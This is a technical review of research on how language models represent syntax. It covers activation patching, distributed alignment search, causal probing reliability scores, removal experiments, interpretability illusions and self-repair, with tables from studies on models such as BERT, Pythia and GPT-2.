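A direction in a layer's output does not show which parts of the model put the information there. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) therefore used activation patching on individual attention heads and feed-forward steps. It tested the same seven filler-gap constructions with a wider vocabulary, mainly in Pythia 1B. The control sentences required the model to match a capital city to its country.

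The maps for the seven constructions were largely alike. Feed-forward steps in the early layers process the filler, and attention in the middle layers moves the information to the verb before the gap. Later feed-forward steps use it to predict the next word. Most of the movement depended on two attention heads in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting from 0. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. The control showed a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka found similar sharing in larger Pythia models and in two Gemma 3 models, though in different layers.

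Checkpoints from Pythia's training show that the model came to use the same components for embedded questions and pseudo-clefts, but at different speeds. By step 4,000, the scores of layer outputs for embedded questions were close to their final level. The scores for pseudo-clefts, which are about a fifteenth as frequent as embedded questions in one corpus, were still lower at step 10,000.

Kumon and Yanaka then applied the method to negative polarity items, words like *any* and *ever* that normally need a particular kind of context. For example, *any* can follow *No student liked* but usually not *The student liked*. Questions, conditionals and *only* also allow such words. The researchers found no common mechanism across eight of these contexts. After *no*, attention moved the information in earlier layers, while conditionals relied on different components from superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka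 suggest that polarity items depend on meaning as well as structure, and that the meanings vary from context to context.

The contrast shows that patching does not find a shared mechanism for every grammatical phenomenon. However, it comes from comparing patterns of scores, with no threshold for how similar two maps must be to count as shared. Two constructions could also use the same heads to carry different information, just as the same neurons can encode two properties along different directions.

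To test whether the three heads matter more widely, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Accuracy on filler-gap sentences improved or stayed the same. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from the verb. The heads therefore seem to help with relations between distant words in general. There is good evidence that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism, but the mechanism does not appear to be specific to them.

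### Whether alignment search overfits

Because DAS is trained, it can learn quirks of its training sentences. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that researchers take a successful alignment as sufficient evidence for their hypothesis about the model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) warns that the variable DAS finds may exist only for the narrow range of inputs used in the search, and that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful.

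Kumon and Yanaka tested this on a second set of sentences with entirely different vocabulary and a different template. Directions that DAS had learned from layer outputs in Pythia 1B did not generalise to the new set, while activation patching gave consistent results on both sets. Even on familiar vocabulary, DAS gave lower scores than patching for attention in the early and middle layers, so a researcher relying on DAS would have placed the mechanism in layers that were too late. When DAS searched within single attention heads, its scores were closer to those from patching, but they still fell on the new sentences. The earlier study had tested held-out constructions, but their templates and continuations partly overlapped with the training data.

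This is a serious criticism of DAS, but patching had an easier task. For each test sentence, patching copies the values from a source with the same vocabulary and structure, so it would work on new words even if the model encoded the filler along a different direction for every verb. DAS has to find one direction that works for all verbs. Its failure on new sentences could mean that it overfitted or that the model has no such direction. Consistent patching results show that the same components carry the information, but not that they encode it in the same way, which is the stronger claim Boguraev and colleagues wanted to test. Patching values from a cleft into a question would test that claim without any training.

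Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, added a stricter control to DAS by training a second direction on the same sentence pairs with the labels flipped and subtracting its score. They studied gaps inside coordinated verb phrases, which people accept to varying degrees. *I know what she looked down and saw* is fine, while *I know what she hates art and loves* is odd. In GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B, directions learned from ordinary embedded questions also worked on these sentences, and worked better the more strongly the model predicted a gap. This suggests that the models use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism for these sentences and partly block it in the odd cases.

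### Directions that work in another language

The evidence from cross-language priming and overlapping neurons did not settle whether a model encodes grammar in the same way in two languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* by using DAS to learn directions in one language and then using those directions to change predictions in another. They studied four multilingual models of 1 to 3.4 billion weights, covering up to fifteen languages and three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and gaps in embedded questions.

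For example, a direction learned from English sentences like *The man near the cabinet is* could change the number of an Italian verb. Across the models and phenomena, directions worked significantly better in other languages than on the controls, which included ungrammatical continuations and the other two phenomena. They worked best between languages with similar syntax, while belonging to the same language family predicted success less consistently.

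Boguraev and colleagues also responded to Kumon and Yanaka's criticism by testing their own directions on the same contexts with new continuations. Transfer remained broadly above the controls for agreement and gaps. They could not test pronouns this way because no suitable alternative continuations existed in all the languages. The results answer part of the criticism, since the directions evidently do more than make one particular word more likely. But the contexts stayed the same, whereas Kumon and Yanaka had also changed the vocabulary and the template.

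The sentences in different languages were close translations, so a direction might encode the meanings of particular words instead of grammar. Boguraev and colleagues argue against this because transfer followed syntactic similarity. But languages with similar syntax, such as Spanish and Portuguese, often have similar words too, which weakens this argument.

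## What a removal result establishes about the model

If BERT predicts words less well after an experimenter removes part of speech from its vectors, this suggests that BERT uses part of speech, whereas unchanged predictions suggest that it doesn't. Both inferences assume that the edit removed all the information about part of speech and nothing else, that the later layers can process the edited vectors normally, and that no other part of the model made up for the loss.

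Concluding that a model uses a property requires different premises from concluding that it does not. A drop in accuracy is evidence of use only if losing the property caused the drop, so the edit must leave other information intact and produce a vector that the later layers can handle. The edit need not remove the property completely. If losing half the information about part of speech already hurts BERT's predictions, BERT was using that information. The conclusion also holds if the model has another way to get the information, since that would only make the drop smaller.

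Accuracy can stay the same after a removal even if BERT uses the property, because BERT may still be using information that the edit left behind or recovering it from elsewhere. Unrelated damage is a less likely explanation, since it usually lowers accuracy. Elazar and colleagues reported a positive result for part of speech and a null result for phrase boundaries, so the first needs to be checked for unrelated damage and the second for information that BERT could still use.

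### Scoring completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) scores interventions on the first two premises. BERT predicted the form of a hidden verb in Wikipedia sentences, as in *the boy with the keys [locks/lock] the door*. The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, *boy*, and were meant to leave the number of the noun just before the verb, *keys*, unchanged.

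To check this, Canby and colleagues trained separate validation probes on unedited vectors from other sentences. They balanced these sentences so that the two nouns' grammatical numbers were unrelated, which kept a probe for one noun's number from relying on the other's. They compared the probes' predictions before and after each edit. In the formulas below, $d$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, it is the difference in the probability of one value.

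After a removal, the probe should have no idea which of the $k$ values is correct. Completeness is therefore

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(P_{\text{after}}, \text{uniform}).$$

For an edit that changes a value, completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to the intended value. Selectivity uses the probe for the other property:

$$s = 1 - \frac{d(Q_{\text{after}}, Q_{\text{before}})}{m},$$

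where $m$ is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean, $2cs/(c+s)$, which is low if either score is low.

For example, suppose the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after number has been removed. That is 0.4 away from an even split, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If the probability that the other noun is plural fell from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. Reliability is then about 0.32.

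The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Changes the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Changes the value, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
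| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three non-linear methods follow the gradient of a neural probe until the probe predicts the other value. RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal prevents linear classifiers from predicting the property. For every method, selectivity eventually fell as the edit became stronger. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

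INLP and AlterRep used the same classifiers in this experiment, so the difference between them comes from how they change the model's representations along the directions those classifiers learned. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal may not be an effective way to study what information a model uses.

### Was the property really gone?

INLP's completeness score of 0.33 is low, but it comes from a stricter test than the usual one. Most studies train a new probe on the edited vectors, which shows whether the information is still available. Canby and colleagues used validation probes that had never been trained on edited vectors. Such a probe can confidently predict "plural" from a vector that contains nothing about number, because it was never trained to give uncertain predictions for vectors like that. Canby and colleagues explain the low scores in much the same way.

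This only partly defends the removal methods, because BERT's later layers, like the fixed probe, have not been retrained on edited vectors. If the probe classifies an edited vector as clearly plural, those layers may also process it as plural, in which case the edit changed the model's input less than the experimenter intended. The low scores therefore mainly weaken null results. They cover only one property in one model, and Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE.

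Edits with higher reliability scores generally changed BERT's choice of verb more, mainly because they were more complete. BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of the original sentences, and AlterRep reversed almost all of these choices at most of the strengths tested. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number, though Canby and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, 2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using edits that change a property's value. They argue that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model encodes a property, so they propose making the edit without a probe, by following the gradient that raises the score of *are* and lowers the score of *is*. This method was more reliable than the earlier ones in both models.

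However, this intervention is poor evidence about whether a model uses number, because it targets the output directly. In the last layer, it only adds a multiple of the difference between the output weights for *are* and *is*. The same method could make *banana* more likely than *is*, but that would not show that the model uses a grammatical property to predict one over the other.

### Was anything else removed?

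The objection to the second premise is that the edit may also have removed correlated features, as in the earlier example of a subject probe that only detects nouns. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that more powerful edits may remove the target property more completely but also damage other features more, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to that property. The non-linear methods in the table, for example, changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly, but their selectivity was only about 0.4, so they also changed much of what the probe could read about the other noun.

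Canby and colleagues kept the natural correlation between the grammatical number of the two nouns in the sentences they used to build the edits, because experimenters often can't control for such correlations. Balancing those sentences would probably have raised selectivity. Selectivity also covers only the properties that experimenters probe. Here that was a single property, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the edit left everything else unchanged.

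The best reply to this objection is to predict an effect too specific for general damage to produce, such as the pattern of agreement errors that Ravfogel and colleagues predicted for AlterRep. Such predictions are a better reason than the difference in completeness scores to prefer changing a value over removing it.

### When a linear subspace holds all of a property

A linear edit can remove a property completely only if some subspace contains all the information about it. Guerner and colleagues set out four conditions that such a subspace must meet. They split each vector into a part inside the subspace and a remainder, and measure how much information each part gives about the property and about the next word in general.

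Measuring how much information about a feature remains after its removal fails as a test when features are correlated. In one example, *walk* occurs only in the plural and makes up 30% of cases, while *goes* occurs only in the singular and makes up the other 70%. One coordinate of the vector encodes number and the other encodes which verb it is. Deleting the number coordinate is the correct edit, but the verb coordinate still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, because each verb occurs in only one number. Requiring zero bits to remain would force the experimenter to delete the verb's identity as well.

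Guerner and colleagues break the correlation by pairing the remainder of one vector with the inside part of another vector chosen at random. In the example, a remainder that encodes *walk* is now paired with each number as often as one that encodes *goes*, so the remainder no longer reveals the number. The researchers then use the mixed vectors to compute the model's own probabilities for singular and plural words, which requires no separate probe. But the model would never compute many of these vectors itself, so the measure relies on it processing unusual vectors sensibly.

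They tested subspaces found with LEACE, each a single direction. A score of 1 means that the condition holds fully.

| Condition | GPT-2 large, verb number | Llama 2 7B, verb number | French GPT-2, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: the remainder says nothing about the property | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation: the inside part holds all information about it | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment: the inside part holds nothing else | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
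| Stability: the remainder keeps everything else | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Removing one direction for verb number did almost no other damage, but it left about a fifth to a quarter of the information about number. The direction alone carried only about half of that information. These figures are approximate, because the score of 1.05 is outside the expected range. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the shortfall came from correlated features or from a non-linear encoding of number.

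Guerner and colleagues then replaced the inside part with one from a context that called for the other number. Both English models chose the intended verb form almost as often as the unedited models had chosen the correct one. So a direction can be enough to control a verb's number without containing everything the model encodes about it. The method failed for French gender, where replacement worked less well than simple removal. They attribute this to the French model, which is smaller than GPT-2 large and was trained on less text. In preliminary experiments, smaller English versions of GPT-2 had also done notably worse than the large one.

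### Can the model process the edited vector normally?

When an experimenter changes the representation of a subject from singular to plural, the result corresponds to a real sentence, with *boys* in place of *boy*. Canby and colleagues object that removing number corresponds to no sentence, because every English noun has grammatical number. The edited vector may be unlike anything BERT normally computes, and a drop in accuracy might show only that BERT handles strange input badly.

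Some English sentences leave a verb's number open. After *The sheep*, a hidden verb could be *is* or *are*, and BERT presumably processes such sentences normally. An experimenter could check whether removing number produces vectors close to the ones BERT computes for these sentences. That would answer the objection for number, but it is harder to think of a natural sentence that leaves open whether a word is a noun, a verb or a determiner.

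Edits that change a value can also produce unnatural vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple proof. Suppose a model's vectors fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because its distance from the origin is $r\sqrt{2}$, or about $1.41r$. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

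They also measured the shift in practice for three methods, including a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). All three produced vectors that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

A shift of this kind is harmless if it lies along directions that the later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural vectors leave inactive, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Whether a shift matters also depends on the claim, since it might be harmless to a claim about the model's output but not to a claim about how a particular layer computes that output.

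Their remedy is to penalise unnatural vectors while training the edit. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the shift without making the edits less accurate. The remedy suits methods like DAS that learn an edit by gradient descent. LEACE moves the vectors as little as possible, but even a small move can take a vector outside its usual range.

### An effect through a route the model does not use

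Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example of such a pathway. Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three units $(x, 0, x)$, and adds them up with weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The output is $0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because its value is always zero. Only the third unit passes $x$ to the output.

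Now we patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. If the source input is 5 and the base input is 1, the units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, yet the unit it normally uses still has the value 1. The difference between the two inputs came from the first unit, and the patch passed it on to the second.

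Removal can go wrong in the same way. Projecting $v$ out of $(x, 0, x)$ leaves $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output is then $-x + x = 0$ for every input. An amnesic experiment on $v$ would therefore destroy the network's performance, although the network normally uses neither of the units in $v$. Mean projection would not produce $v$, because the second unit is always zero, so its class means cannot differ. The risk is greater for directions chosen by their effect on the output, as in DAS.

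Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The test sentences name two people and then repeat one name, as in *Mary and John met, and John handed a drink to*. The model completes them with the other name, here *Mary*, partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers looked for information about this order inside a feed-forward step that earlier work had found to contribute little. The step computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 directions can't affect its output.

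They measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward step | −8% |
| One direction in it, found by DAS | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the layer's output, found by DAS | 140.7% |
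| The part of that direction that can affect later steps | 127.5% |

Replacing the feed-forward step's value along one direction had a large effect, even though replacing every number in the step had almost none. Most of the large effect depended on the disconnected part of that direction. The direction in the layer's output passed the same test, so subspace patching does not always mislead.

### Is it an illusion?

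In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information over many units, and argue that a useful method should find them.

They also argue that the test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the faithful direction is the third unit alone, $(0, 0, 1)$. The part of this direction that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching with that part alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the intended change.

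That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, would make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling actually restores the full change to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction $v$, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, here $(0, 2, 1)$, and the useful part of both vectors points along it. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates faithful directions from misleading ones.

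Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the patches in GPT-2's feed-forward step made the model choose the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work, they often see success rates around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that halves the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

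The first two rows of the table matter more here than the dispute over the word. If replacing a whole component with values from another sentence has no effect, but changing it along one direction does, the second edit has probably created a combination of values that the component does not normally produce. Anyone who finds a large effect from a subspace can make this comparison. Makelov and colleagues concede that the toy network's distinction between faithful and dormant units is artificial, because rotating the coordinates exchanges their roles. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

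### Did another part of the model take over?

The main reason to doubt a null result is that other parts of the model may compensate for what was removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts like *Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of*. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt. In some examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the correct answer. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than its direct contribution to the answer would suggest.

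In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If removing a head that contributes 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct word's score.

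Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup in the usual sense. Before predicting a word, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so rescaling enlarges what remains, including other evidence for the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Removing a property also tends to shorten a vector, so the same rescaling could hide some of the damage in an amnesic experiment, although they did not test this.

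These studies removed components, but Elazar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed part-of-speech information from an early layer of BERT and later layers recovered it. A null result is more convincing if a probe confirms that the property has not returned in later layers, or if the edit is in the last layer, after which no layer can restore it. The phrase-boundary experiment edited the last layer, so the remaining doubt is whether INLP removed everything BERT could use.

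### Being necessary and carrying a computation

Even if all the premises hold, a positive result shows only that the model's behaviour depends on some information at a particular place. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested how much more one can infer about attention heads, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights on tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

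The study applies four tests to the head. Removing the head should reduce performance on the task, and a probe should decode the task from the head's output. Restoring that output should bring performance back. Moving it into a different prompt should make the model carry out the original prompt's computation on the new prompt.

For clock arithmetic in Qwen, the last test failed after the others succeeded. Removing five heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other tasks. Restoring the most important head's output at the prompt repaired 82% of the harm from removing it. Quirke then moved this head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same operation. The head apparently carried general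 information about the prompt, not the instruction to add.

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and none showed a clean transfer. The models may still have a transferable representation of an operation, because the procedure detected known transferable vectors only in prompts that left the task open, with no competing instruction to override. The results for heads are also point estimates without full statistical tests. The tasks don't test grammar, so the results don't contradict the evidence that directions for filler-gap constructions transfer between sentences. They do show why evidence of transfer is stronger than evidence from removal alone.

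### Does internal structure predict grammatical behaviour?

Agarwal and colleagues probed 32 models and found no reliable relation between how clearly a model's vectors encode grammar and how often the model makes mistakes. If models use the grammar that researchers find in their vectors, those that encode it more clearly should make fewer mistakes. The study's main probe learns a linear map under which the distance between two words' vectors reflects the number of grammatical links separating them, and it is scored by the share of a sentence's links it recovers.

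Across models, the regression of BLiMP accuracy on this score had a slope of 0.133 (p = 0.117), and the score explained about 5% of the variation after adjustment. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a weak relation is still possible. The models' overall accuracies also fell in a fairly narrow range, roughly 78% to 86%, which makes any relation harder to detect. For subject-verb agreement, however, the slope was slightly negative, and low statistical power alone doesn't explain that well.

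Comparing scores within each model avoids the problem of narrow range. Agarwal and colleagues compared the probe's scores when the model preferred the acceptable version of a sentence with its scores when the model preferred the unacceptable one. In over 85% of BLiMP's 67 tests, the two sets of scores overlapped substantially for most models.

A defender of probing could reply that the probe recovers the whole tree, most of which is irrelevant to any one test, and that it uses the layer where the tree is easiest to read. That need not be the layer the model relies on, as the removal experiments on BERT showed. Anyone who replies this way gives up the idea that a high probe score reveals grammatical competence. The effect of removing a property might still predict behaviour better, but Agarwal and colleagues did not remove anything, so their study can't settle this.

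### English, BERT and larger models

The evidence covers a narrow range of models. In Graichen and colleagues' review of work up to July 2025, the four most studied models account for 62% of the results. Of the 337 articles, 59% studied only models that use context on both sides, like BERT, while 28% studied only left-to-right models, the kind behind most current systems, and 13% compared the two. The imbalance is shrinking, since left-to-right models have dominated in recent years.

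The studies also cover a narrow range of phenomena. Most articles (62%) examine a single category of syntax, and the most studied categories are those that existing software can label easily, such as part of speech and agreement. Models do well on these, but their performance is weaker and more variable on binding and filler-gap dependencies, which far fewer of the reviewed studies cover. Most of the work is on English, which has little agreement and fairly fixed word order, so results about how a model encodes number may not carry over to languages with richer word endings. Guerner and colleagues' French result can't settle this, because the quality of the model changed along with the language.

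Researchers have tested the premises themselves on somewhat larger models. Khorasani and colleagues report completeness and selectivity for models up to Llama-3-8B, and Guerner and colleagues tested models up to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Acevedo and colleagues edited the vectors of the far larger DeepSeek-V3, but they measured similarity between sentences, not the model's predictions. No one appears to have published an amnesic probing experiment on a model of that size, with or without the newer removal methods. Closed weights prevent such experiments on commercial chatbots, but researchers can already edit DeepSeek-V3's vectors.
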